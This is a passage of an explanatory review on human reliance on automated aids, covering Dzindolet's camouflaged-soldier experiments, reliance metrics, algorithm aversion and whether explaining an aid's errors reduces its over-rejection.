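# Does explaining why an automated system may be wrong reduce over-rejection of it?

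## What counts as wrongly rejecting an automated aid, and how is it measured?

An automated aid is a system that gives a person a judgement or recommendation, which the person may follow or reject. Examples include a collision alarm, a program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray, and a language model that answers a question. People often reject aids that are better at the task than they are. In 1999 Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck had college students work through 200 trials and then told them that their automated aid had made half as many errors as they had. Still, 67% of the students chose to ignore the aid's decisions, as Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) report in *A Framework of Automation Use*.

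One proposed remedy for over-rejection is to tell people why an aid may err, which Mary Dzindolet's group tried in an experiment published in 2003. To judge whether this works, researchers must first decide when a rejection is a mistake, and the answer depends a good deal on how they ask.

Most later work uses the terms of Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse", or over-rejection. They say disuse commonly results from false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the hazard is. Suppose an alarm catches 95% of faults and also sounds on 5% of normal readings. If one reading in a thousand is a fault, only about one alarm in fifty is genuine, so an operator who ignores the alarm may be acting sensibly.

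Dzindolet and colleagues define disuse as failing to rely on an aid when a rational person would, which is when relying on it brings larger gains or smaller losses. This depends on both the aid's reliability, meaning the share of cases in which it is right, and the person's own accuracy, so rejecting a good aid is not always wrong. Someone who is right 80% of the time loses nothing by setting aside an aid that is right 70% of the time, unless there is some way to identify the cases where the aid does better.

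### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the aid's answer or handing it the decision. Lee and See use a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs influence attitudes, attitudes influence intentions and intentions influence behaviour. Other factors can stop trust from leading to reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Operators who trust themselves more than the machine also tend to choose manual control.

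In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at .425 with their tendency to follow its recommendations, accounting for only 18% of the variation in that tendency. Lee and See cite a finding from Dzindolet's group that people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but then rejected the automated aids more often. Higher trust on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that over-rejection has fallen.

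Trust is calibrated when it matches what the aid can do. Lee and See add two requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. If an aid's reliability drops from 95% to 60% and a user's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is whether a user trusts the right parts of the system at the right times. For example, a driver might trust a lane-keeping system on a dry motorway but not in snow. A person can have the right level of trust on average and still follow the aid when it is wrong.

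That leaves two standards for judging a single decision. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the advice was right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the person could expect the AI to do better than they would. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, a person is right 75% of the time, and nothing in a given case signals whether the aid is wrong. The person's best policy is to always follow the aid, even though they will follow bad advice in 10% of cases. Those cases count as over-reliance by the outcome standard but not by the strategy standard.

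Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that if an aid's errors are random, a person should always rely on it if it performs better than they do overall, and never if it performs worse. If some errors are systematic, the person may learn to recognise them and end up more accurate than either would be alone. Knowing why an aid fails can therefore help someone sort good advice from bad only if the failures have a pattern. Otherwise, it can only raise or lower their reliance on all the aid's advice.

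### Assigning a cause to an error

Explaining errors may also change what people blame for them. Psychologists use the term attribution for the cause a person assigns to an event. Fritz Heider, whose 1958 book started this line of research, distinguished causes inside the actor, such as ability, from causes in the situation, such as a hard task. Harold Kelley then described how people choose between them by considering whether others behave the same way in that situation, whether this actor behaves that way elsewhere, and whether the behaviour recurs. From the 1970s, Bernard Weiner also asked whether the cause is stable or passing and whether anyone can control it. If a program fails to find a soldier in a photograph because the lens was smudged, the cause is outside the program and temporary. If the program failed because it uses a rule that detects only contrast, the cause is inside the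 program and will make it miss the next well-hidden soldier too. Control is difficult to apply to machines because a program cannot try harder, although its designer could have chosen a different rule. Lee and See similarly distinguish acute faults, after which trust falls and then recovers, from chronic faults, which keep reducing trust until operators understand them and learn to work around them.

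### The camouflaged-soldier task

Much of the early evidence comes from one laboratory task, which Dzindolet and colleagues used in several studies. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma. About half the slides showed one soldier, camouflaged to varying degrees, and the rest showed only terrain. Each slide stayed on the screen for about three quarters of a second. The aid was a "contrast detector", which the experimenters described as a computer routine that rapidly scanned the photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. It displayed either the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. The students had to say whether a soldier was there, taking as long as they liked, and rate their confidence on a five-point scale. According to the instructions, missing a soldier and reporting one who was not there were equally serious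 errors.

In one version, the detector gave its result before the student answered. Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, ran it with 91 students and 226 slides. Some students worked without an aid, and the others had one that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Following signal detection theory, the researchers used confidence ratings to plot a curve showing how well each student separated slides with a soldier from slides without one. The error rate was one minus the area under that curve, so 0 is perfect and .5 is guessing. It was .27 when the detector was wrong and .13 when it was right. At all three levels of reliability, students erred more by following the aid when it was wrong than by ignoring it when it was right.

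In the other version, from studies the group reported in 1999, the students saw the slide, answered, and rated their confidence before seeing the detector's answer. At the end, some of them learned how many errors they and the detector had made. Each student then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's on ten randomly picked trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Even among those who had just learned that the detector had made far fewer errors, 81% chose their own.

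The stakes were small. A student who erred on 20% of slides, paired with a detector that erred on 10%, gave up 50 cents on average by refusing it. Participants' written reasons suggest that they considered more than accuracy. In one of the experiments, 23% of participants said they trusted the aid less than themselves, and about 17% of those who had worked with the automated aid felt some moral obligation to rely on their own performance. The first reason points to an appraisal error, in which a student wrongly believes her own answers are better, and the second to an intent error, in which a student knows the detector did better but keeps his own answers anyway. More information about the detector may do little to correct an intent error.

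Dzindolet and colleagues read the contrast between the two versions as a sign of automation bias, a term Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined for using a machine's cue as a substitute for one's own search. The verdict can replace that search only when it comes first. This reading is plausible, but they call the evidence indirect because it compares separate studies. The versions also differed in more than order, since one scored errors on each slide and the other recorded a single decision about payment, which some participants made after feedback. The procedure clearly determines whether this task produces over-reliance or over-rejection, but it is much less clear which part of the procedure is responsible.

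The group also defined misuse and disuse differently in 2001 and 2003. In the 2001 slide-by-slide analysis, misuse is the probability of an error when the aid was wrong, and disuse is the probability of an error when it was right. In the 2003 report, misuse is choosing to rely on an aid that does worse than oneself, and disuse is choosing to rely on oneself when the aid does better. A disuse figure of 13% in the first sense therefore cannot be compared directly with one of 81% in the second.

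### Scoring reliance

The single choice has a clear benchmark because the error counts show which option pays more. But it yields only one all-or-nothing observation per person, so it cannot identify a student who would have preferred the detector's answers on the hard slides and her own on the easy ones.

Error rates split by whether the aid was right give more detail but lack a baseline. A student who ignored the detector would still miss some soldiers, and those misses would count as disuse whenever the detector had found the soldier. If the slides the detector got wrong were no harder than the others, that student would have the same error rate on both sets. The difference between .27 and .13 is therefore better evidence of the aid's influence than either number alone.

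For numerical estimates, such as a forecast or a price, researchers often use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first estimates 40, hears 60 from the aid and settles on 45 has moved a quarter of the way to the advice, giving it a weight of .25. A weight of zero means ignoring the advice, and one means adopting it. The best weight is usually below one even for a superior aid, because averaging the two estimates cancels some of their error. If the estimates are unbiased and their errors independent, with variances $\sigma_p^2$ for the person and $\sigma_a^2$ for the aid, the best weight is $\sigma_p^2/(\sigma_p^2+\sigma_a^2)$. For an aid whose typical error is half the person's, the best weight is .8, so a person who gives it a weight of .25 is over-rejecting it by a wide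 margin.

Schemmer and colleagues designed their measure for choices between fixed answers. The person answers, sees the advice, and answers again. Only cases where the first answer and the advice differ count, since agreement tells us nothing about who relied on whom. This gives two scores:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases: first wrong, advice right, final right}}{\text{cases: first wrong, advice right}}$$

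$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases: first right, advice wrong, final right}}{\text{cases: first right, advice wrong}}$$

The rate of over-rejection is one minus relative AI reliance, and the rate of over-reliance is one minus relative self-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, compare this scheme with the older practice of scoring only the final answer. The two methods disagree in four of the eight possible patterns.

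| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Scored on the final answer | Scored against the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not scored |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not scored |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | over-rejection |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | over-reliance |
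| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not scored |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not scored |

The top row matters most in practice. The older scheme counts people as over-reliant even if they would have been wrong without the aid and it only confirmed their answer.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their scores with 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict. The other half also saw the words that most influenced it, which explained the verdict but not why it might be wrong. With the highlighted words, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, a borderline significant difference (p = .05). Relative self-reliance changed little, from 72% to 69%. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without the highlights and 4.40 with them, so a trust questionnaire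 alone would have shown no effect.

By the strategy standard, participants who mostly kept their own answers were not making a mistake, so calling the low figure under-reliance is questionable. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, and they gave participants no accuracy figure. The participants' own first answers were right about 55% of the time, slightly more often than the AI's.

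Reporting both scores guards against the common mistake of seeing high agreement with correct predictions as a cure for over-rejection when people also accept most incorrect ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw explanations from a language model agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct predictions but recovered from only 16.2% of its incorrect ones. People who instead saw the AI's predicted probabilities agreed with 75.8% of the correct predictions and recovered from 37.5% of the incorrect ones.

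A single "appropriate reliance" score that combines following good advice with overriding bad advice can rise just because people follow the aid more often. Suppose an aid is right with probability $r$, and an intervention raises the rate at which people follow it by $d$, equally for good and bad advice. The combined score then changes by $rd-(1-r)d=(2r-1)d$. If the aid is right 75% of the time, a ten-point rise in agreement adds five points to the score, though people are no better at telling good advice from bad. Something like this seems to have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Explanations raised the combined score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

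Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Ten scored it in the older way, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme based on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was accuracy of the final decision, although it cannot show whether the reliance behind a correct answer was appropriate. Twenty of the 22 had people answer before seeing the advice, at least in part. That is the only way to know what someone would have done alone, but it means people must abandon an answer they have already given to follow advice that differs from it. The soldier experiments suggest this may make over-rejection more likely. Twenty experiments also used novices, many of them crowd workers with no stake in the task.

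Over-rejection gets less attention than over-reliance. Eight of the studies report a score for under-reliance, while 13 report one for over-reliance. Most also treat reliance as constant throughout a session, but the students in the soldier task rejected the detector after watching it make mistakes over 200 slides.

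## Why do people reject an aid after seeing it make mistakes?

People tend to expect a lot of a machine before they have seen it work. In one of the soldier-detection experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues first reported in 1999 and published in full in 2002, half the participants were told they would see the contrast detector's verdict on each of 200 slides, and the other half were told they would see the previous participant's answers. Both groups were warned that their aid was not perfect, then guessed how many errors it would make. The average guess was about 14 for the detector (93% correct) and 46 for the previous participant (77% correct).

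The group explained later rejection by a prior belief that automation works almost without error, which they called a perfect automation schema. Someone who holds this belief notices a machine's mistake because it is unexpected, remembers it, and ends up thinking the machine is worse than it is. They already expect a fellow student to make mistakes. A detector that is right 90% of the time makes 20 errors in 200 slides, which is six more than participants predicted for a detector but 26 fewer than they predicted for a student. The schema would explain why people who said they preferred automated aids still rejected them more often than human ones.

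### The reasons students gave

The students who chose to be paid for their own answers also gave written reasons that suggest other motives. Among those who had learned that they and the aid made about the same number of errors, 71% said they would not earn more by relying on the aid. This does not explain why they preferred their own answers, since either choice would pay the same. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that self-reliance gave the students an illusion of control, a term from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who found that people often behave illogically to feel in control.

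Others distrusted the aid, and some felt a duty to rely on themselves. One of these last students wrote that "anything earned should be based on how well I did or didn't do." This sense of duty was much more common among students who had worked with a human aid (24 of 55) than with the detector (9 of 54). Students may have felt worse about being paid for another student's work than for a program's. Duty explains some refusals of the detector, but it cannot explain why people would reject machines more often than they reject other people.

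The students wrote down these reasons after choosing, so some may be after-the-fact justifications. Still, they show that students who made the same choice could have quite different reasons for it.

### Are high expectations to blame?

High expectations should at first make people rely too much on an aid. High expectations can explain rejection only if people lose more trust in a machine after an error than they would in a person, or if people with the highest expectations lose the most trust.

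Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, tested the second possibility. Their questionnaire had one scale for high expectations of automation and another for all-or-none thinking about its performance, roughly the view that a system either works or does not. In two studies, participants completed the questionnaire, worked with imperfect aids and reported their trust. The two scales were only weakly related. People who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the aid's errors, but people with high expectations did not. Expecting few errors therefore seems to do little harm to trust unless a person also takes an error as proof that the machine does not work. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes the schema similarly, with users seeing an algorithm's error as a sign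 of fundamental inadequacy but more readily attributing a person's error to the situation.

Evidence on the first possibility is less favourable to the schema. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023) gave people a simulated medical X-ray task with support described as coming from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The support was perfect at first, then made errors, then was perfect again. Trust fell and recovered in the usual way, and people were no less forgiving of the AI than of the humans. They trusted the expert most, the AI next and the novice least.

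That ordering also suggests another explanation for the guesses of 14 and 46 errors. The human aid in that experiment was the previous participant, another student doing an unfamiliar task. Participants may have expected the detector to make fewer errors than a novice without believing that machines are nearly perfect.

### Mistakes that anyone could spot

Errors on easy tasks may reduce trust in an aid more than errors on difficult ones. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) ran two target-detection studies that varied where the aid failed. In the first, it missed targets only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and the errors were either misses or false alarms. In both studies, people who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. They also became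 more willing to report a target and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

In the first study, rejecting the aid that missed easy targets was a serious mistake, because it missed none of the difficult ones, where people needed help most. People seem to have reasoned that anything that fails at an easy task must be worse at a hard one. This is usually a good guess about a person, but different tasks may be hard for a program. A contrast detector could miss a soldier in plain view whose uniform matches the brightness of the hillside, yet detect one that a person would overlook.

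In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, presented in 2026, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman studied mistakes that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. Participants in their first experiment avoided an algorithm that made such mistakes, but less so when their expertise was boosted. In two further experiments, blatant mistakes put participants off more than mistakes that were just as wrong but harder to spot, both with a predictive model in an estimation task and with a language model in a reasoning task. Participants in these two experiments avoided another person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm, which a belief specific to machines would not easily explain. The results suggest that novices, who can only check an adviser on easy cases, give those cases a great deal of weight whether the adviser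 is a person or a machine.

People may not reject an aid if they cannot see its errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model instructed to argue for a chosen answer. The questions were hard, and a separate group of students got only 47% right when choosing between two options. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Reliance was high in the early conversations and fell only when participants had evidence that the model was inaccurate.

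### An experiment where easy errors made little difference

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to be especially damaging to reliance on generative AI, which can fail at tasks people find simple and succeed at ones they find hard. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price for each diagram, and participants who bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think using the tool is worth.

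The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, compared with 25 for those who had seen errors on hard ones, but the difference was not significant (p = .16). The researchers had planned the sample to detect a difference of about five cents. Since average bids differed by only six cents between one error and five, they could easily have missed a modest effect of easy errors.

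Two other results suggest there may have been one. Ratings of how useful AI is for getting things done changed less favourably after easy errors than after hard ones (p = .036). Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. The second result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

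An error on an easy task is also different from an error that is easy to spot. In target detection, an error on an easy task is easy to spot, because a person who can see the soldier can also see that the aid missed him. In the diagram task, participants could compare the result with the intended sketch whether the diagram was simple or complex, and Anthis and colleagues regard errors on both as about equally noticeable. If what matters is how easy an error is to spot, their result is compatible with the findings on blatant mistakes.

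The bids also give a rough check on whether people overreacted to errors. Someone who cared only about average earnings and expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen would bid 45 cents after one error in ten, 35 after three and 25 after five. Participants bid less than this in every condition, and the shortfall was largest for the best tool, at 18 cents, compared with 4 for the worst. Between the best and worst tools, bids fell by only 6 cents, while the tool's value fell by 20. Participants undervalued a good tool and reacted too little to errors, the reverse of what the schema predicts. Some of the shortfall may reflect dislike of risk, or participants' doubt about their own prompts, which they had to write themselves in this phase.

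### How much one failure counts

Researchers who ask for trust ratings throughout a task usually find that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. In a 1992 study by John Lee and Neville Moray, people ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant over three days. Their trust rose slowly while a pump worked and dropped sharply at the two points when it failed. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that the participants still rarely switched between automatic and manual control within a session.

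In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) examined the pattern with an aid that failed more often. Each of 75 participants studied 150 pictures and then completed 40 trials, trying each time to pick the familiar picture from a pair. In each trial, they chose a picture, saw a recommendation from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, chose again, learned whether their final choice was correct, and rated their trust in the aid. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did.

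This asymmetry is not in itself a bias. Take a user who has seen $n$ cases, estimates the aid's reliability as the share $m$ it got right, and gives every case equal weight. The next case changes the estimate as follows:

$$\text{after a success: } +\frac{1-m}{n+1} \qquad\qquad \text{after a failure: } -\frac{m}{n+1}$$

A failure therefore moves the estimate $m/(1-m)$ times as far as a success. One failure cancels about 13 successes if the user estimates the aid's reliability at 93%, as participants did for the contrast detector, but only about three if the estimate is 77%, as it was for a fellow student. High expectations alone can make a machine's errors look more damaging than a person's, even to a fair-minded user. But that user's estimate will still settle at the aid's true reliability. People must either give failures extra weight or misjudge their own accuracy to end up rejecting an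 aid that is more accurate than they are.

Yang and colleagues found signs that participants weighed the aid's recommendations in a distorted way. Trust in the aid fell more after a wrong recommendation when the participant's final answer was also wrong, although the recommendation was equally bad either way. It also fell slightly more when the participant had been right before seeing the recommendation, but this difference was only marginally significant. Trust rose more after a correct recommendation when the participant had first been wrong. People seem to judge an aid partly by how the case turned out and partly by whether they could have managed without it. Judging it by whether they could have managed alone would make errors on easy cases especially damaging to trust, because people can manage those cases without help.

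### Aversion and appreciation

The best-known evidence that seeing an algorithm err makes people avoid it comes from Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), who named the effect algorithm aversion. In five studies, participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, watched a human make them, watched both or watched neither. One task was to predict how well business-school applicants would do, and another was to rank US states by airline passengers. Participants then chose whether to tie their bonus to the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* recounts that this happened in two kinds of task, and that in one of them the humans made nearly twice as much error as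 the algorithm. Because some participants had not seen the algorithm's forecasts, the design separates the effect of watching it err from any general dislike of algorithms.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the opposite preference and called it algorithm appreciation. Across several tasks, including estimates from a photograph and forecasts of which songs would be popular, lay people moved their answers further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The preference was weaker when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people who made forecasts for a living.

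The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues mostly measured how people treat advice before seeing it fail, while Dietvorst and colleagues measured how people treat it afterwards. The alternative also matters, since people may prefer an algorithm to a stranger's opinion but prefer their own opinion to the algorithm. Part of the disagreement is over definitions. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some researchers use "aversion" only when the algorithm is recognisably the better option, while others use it for any basic disapproval of algorithms. Only the first definition matches over-rejection.

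People who see an aid make errors do not always lose their initial preference for it. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, where people learned the correct answers as they went, language models persuaded them 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. *The guarded engagement loop* adds that someone who sees a language model fail may keep using it but in a different way, for instance by limiting what they ask of it. An experiment with a single accept-or-reject choice would miss that change.

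Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed another mechanism in 2020, in which people become less sensitive to additional error as errors grow. The difference between a perfect forecast and one slightly off then feels larger than the difference between two bad forecasts. For example, suppose disappointment equals the square root of the error. An algorithm that is always off by 9 causes a disappointment of 3. A human who is exactly right half the time and off by 25 the other half causes an average disappointment of 2.5, despite a larger average error of 12.5. Someone with these preferences would choose the human even knowing that the algorithm is more accurate.

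### Doubting the machine or disliking it

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, offers a way to separate doubts about an algorithm's ability from dislike of using it. In the model, a person judges a piece of work after learning whether a human or an algorithm produced it and getting some indication of its quality. Aversion is the gap between how they judge the two:

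$$\text{aversion}=\frac{\tau_q}{\tau_q+\tau_\eta}\,(\mu_H-\mu_A)+(c_A-c_H)$$

Here $\mu_H$ and $\mu_A$ are the average abilities the person expects of humans and algorithms, and $c_H$ and $c_A$ are the person's distaste for accepting work from each. The fraction depends on how precise the person's prior expectations are ($\tau_q$) and how precisely they can see the quality of the work ($\tau_\eta$). Half of the gap in expected ability affects the judgement if the two are equally precise, but only a tenth does if the view of quality is nine times as precise as the prior expectations. Seeing quality more precisely therefore reduces aversion that comes from beliefs but not aversion that comes from dislike. These two kinds of aversion correspond roughly to the appraisal and intent errors in the soldier experiments.

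Antoniou tested this by asking 349 people in the UK to judge whether five answers to economics questions were correct. Three groups saw the same answers, but one was told they came from economists, one was told they came from chatbots, and one was told nothing about the source. Half the participants saw questions with a mathematical answer, and half saw questions that called for judgement, where prior beliefs should matter more. Each participant's score was the number of answers they judged correct minus the number they judged incorrect. Scores on the judgement questions were 0.26 higher when participants were told the answers came from economists rather than chatbots (p = .42), while scores on the mathematical questions were 0.12 higher when they were told the answers came from chatbots (p = .75).

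These results show no aversion, but they provide little evidence about what would cause it if it existed. The study had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect. Participants also judged the supposedly less clear questions more accurately than the mathematical ones, so the two sets may not have differed in precision as the model requires. Participants learned which answers were right only at the end, so the study did not test how people react after seeing a source fail.

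The distinction still helps interpret the soldier experiments. Telling students how many errors they and the detector had made should have removed most doubts about its ability. Most still chose to rely on themselves, so dislike or a sense of duty seems to be the main cause. But Antoniou's model compares two outside sources, whereas the students compared the detector with themselves. Some may have doubted the counts or expected to do better on other slides, and many wrote that they trusted the detector less.

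### Which of these could an explanation change?

If people reject an aid because an error violated their expectations, explaining why it errs should help by making its errors less surprising. Huber and colleagues' results suggest that lowering expectations alone will not be enough. The explanation has to show people who think in all-or-none terms that an aid can fail in one kind of case and still be good in others.

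Explanations should help most with obvious errors, because the harm comes from people drawing the wrong conclusion about how the aid works. Madhavan and colleagues recommended giving operators specific information about an aid's functional limitations, so that operators could better judge where the aid is more accurate than they are. If a detector misses a soldier in plain view, someone who knows that it detects only contrast has less reason to conclude that it will also miss hidden soldiers.

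An explanation may or may not reduce the extra weight that users give to failures. A user who learns that an error had a temporary cause has a good reason to give it less weight. But if the bad outcome itself lowers trust further, knowing the cause does not change that outcome.

Explaining an aid's errors should do little to persuade people who want a chance at a perfect forecast or who feel they ought to decide for themselves. A student who thinks her pay should reflect her own work can accept the experimenter's explanation about contrast and still reject the detector. Training against self-reliance addresses that motive more directly. If many people reject aids for such reasons, explaining the errors will raise trust ratings more than it changes choices.

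## What happened when Dzindolet and colleagues explained why the aid might err?

If students reject a good detector because its mistakes make no sense to them, explaining the mistakes should make them more willing to use it. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) tested this in the last of three studies in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. Students who knew why the detector might err trusted and relied on it more, even when it was worse at the task than they were.

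The three studies involved 219 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma, who did the camouflaged-soldier task with a simulated "contrast detector". According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review by Shane Mueller and colleagues, the experimenters told students at the start how the detector worked and that it was not always accurate. Students then rated their confidence in themselves and in the detector, how much they trusted it and how much they relied on it. After the slides, they rated the same things again and explained their ratings.

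### Study 1: trust before any errors

Study 1 examined how people regard an automated aid before using it. Halpin, Johnson and Thornberry reported in 1973 that people tend to have negative expectations of automation, but students in the group's own earlier work had expected the detector to make far fewer errors than a fellow student. Those students were estimating only accuracy, and someone can think a machine is accurate without wanting to depend on it. In 2003, students initially considered the detector both reliable and trustworthy.

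This makes it less likely that students rejected the detector simply because they disliked taking advice from a computer. Their trust fell during the session, so something they saw must have lowered it. But their initial trust was probably shallow, because they had only the experimenters' description to go on and risked nothing by rating the detector highly.

### Study 2: a running score, with and without the detector's answers

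Dzindolet and colleagues believed that people decide whether to use an aid by comparing how accurate they think it is with how accurate they think they are. In their 2001 framework, the researchers called the result the aid's perceived utility. Either estimate can be wrong, and people tend to overrate their own work. Making an aid more reliable will therefore not lead people to use it more unless they come to think it is more accurate than they are.

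Showing students how well they and the detector are doing should correct their estimates of both. In 2000, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce found that students were less likely to reject the detector when feedback, given after each slide or at the end, showed that it outperformed them. Study 2 tested whether such feedback still works when students can also see the detector's individual answers.

According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, the experimenters set one version of the detector to make half as many errors as the average student in Study 1, and another to make twice as many. A bar graph showed students a running comparison of their own error rate and the detector's. Some students saw the detector's answer to each slide after giving their own, while others never saw its answers.

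Only one group relied on the detector appropriately. These students had continuous feedback showing that it was doing better than they were, and they could not see its individual errors. Students who had the same feedback but could also see the detector's answers did not rely on it appropriately.

This is odd if people care only about accuracy, because the students who saw the answers had all the information the others had and more. If the graph moved after every slide, the others could have worked out most of what the answers would have shown. There were only two possible answers, so if the detector's bar rose and the student's did not, the detector must have been wrong and the student right. But few people would work this out from a small movement in a bar, whereas anyone would notice the word "absent" just after seeing a soldier. People seem to respond to how an error looks as well as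 to how many errors there are.

However, the result does not prove that glaring errors lowered trust in the detector. Students who never saw the detector's answers had only the graph to judge it by, while those who saw them could form their own impression and would have noticed every disagreement. A student who overrates her own eyesight will blame most disagreements on the detector, including many in which it was right. Over 200 slides, that could gradually reduce her trust even if the detector never missed an obvious soldier.

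Hiding the aid's answers is also not a workable remedy when the aid's job is to advise someone, because a person who cannot see the advice can only hand over the whole task or refuse to. So Dzindolet and colleagues next tried a remedy for people who do see the aid's errors.

### Study 3: a reason for the mistakes

In Study 3, the experimenters told students that the detector can make mistakes because shading from a tree sometimes takes a human-like form. Students also saw the detector's cumulative performance after the first 100 slides.

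*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* does not make clear whether students learned about the shading before the first slide or later. The timing matters because a reason given beforehand could make an error less surprising, while one given afterwards could only change how students interpreted errors they had already seen. The wording fits a warning given in advance, since it describes mistakes the detector can make rather than a particular mistake.

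Students who had watched the detector err distrusted it even when it was reliable, if they were not told why it might err. Explaining this increased their trust in the detector and their reliance on it. Dzindolet and colleagues add that this happened "even when the trust was unwarranted", which the review's summary of the findings does not mention. Students with the worse detector relied on it as much as students with the better one, so the explanation reduced disuse of the better detector but increased misuse of the worse one.

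The sentence about shading could not have helped students tell the two detectors apart, because it applied equally to both and gave no indication of how often shading would cause errors. But students also knew how the detector had done on the first 100 slides, which should have made the difference clear. According to the review, they did rate the reliable detector as more trustworthy. Once they had an explanation, however, the detector's reliability did not affect whether they relied on it.

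People had ignored differences in reliability before, without any explanation of errors. In a 1993 flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, which Dzindolet and colleagues recount in their framework, participants did two tasks by hand while an automated system handled a third, monitoring. They relied on the system too much whether it was right 87.5% or 56.25% of the time, and appropriately only when its reliability kept changing. People may therefore often rely equally on good and bad aids, and explaining the errors may only have changed how much they relied on both.

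### How large would the change have to be?

The group's idea that people compare the aid with themselves makes it possible to work out how much an explanation would have to change a student's view. Suppose a student counts each of the detector's errors as $w$ of her own, and chooses the detector if

$$w \times \text{detector's errors} < \text{own errors}$$

If the detector makes half as many errors as a student does, she rejects it only if $w$, the weight she gives to its errors relative to her own, is above 2. If it makes twice as many, she accepts it only if $w$ is below one half. So if the same student would reject the better detector without an explanation and accept the worse one with one, the explanation must have cut $w$ by more than three quarters.

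One sentence about trees had a surprisingly large effect. Perhaps students treated the explanation as an excuse and stopped counting errors once they had a reason for them. A detector with 80 errors would then seem much like one with 20, which would explain the equal reliance. The students may also have taken the explanation as an endorsement. Experimenters who can say exactly what confuses a program seem to understand it, and if they still offer it as an aid, they presumably think it is worth using.

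Endorsement alone can change how people respond to a machine. In 1995, Bliss, Dunn and Fuller found that publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced the "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore an alarm that has been wrong before. To separate the effect of endorsement from that of explanation, Study 3 would have needed a group that heard an empty reason, such as "since the program is not perfect, mistakes can be made". If those students had come to rely on the detector just as much, the explanation about trees would not have caused the increase.

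Learning that the detector could fail is a less likely cause, because all the students had heard at the start that it was not always accurate. The explanation might still have reminded them of this at a useful moment.

### Why the group thought explaining worked

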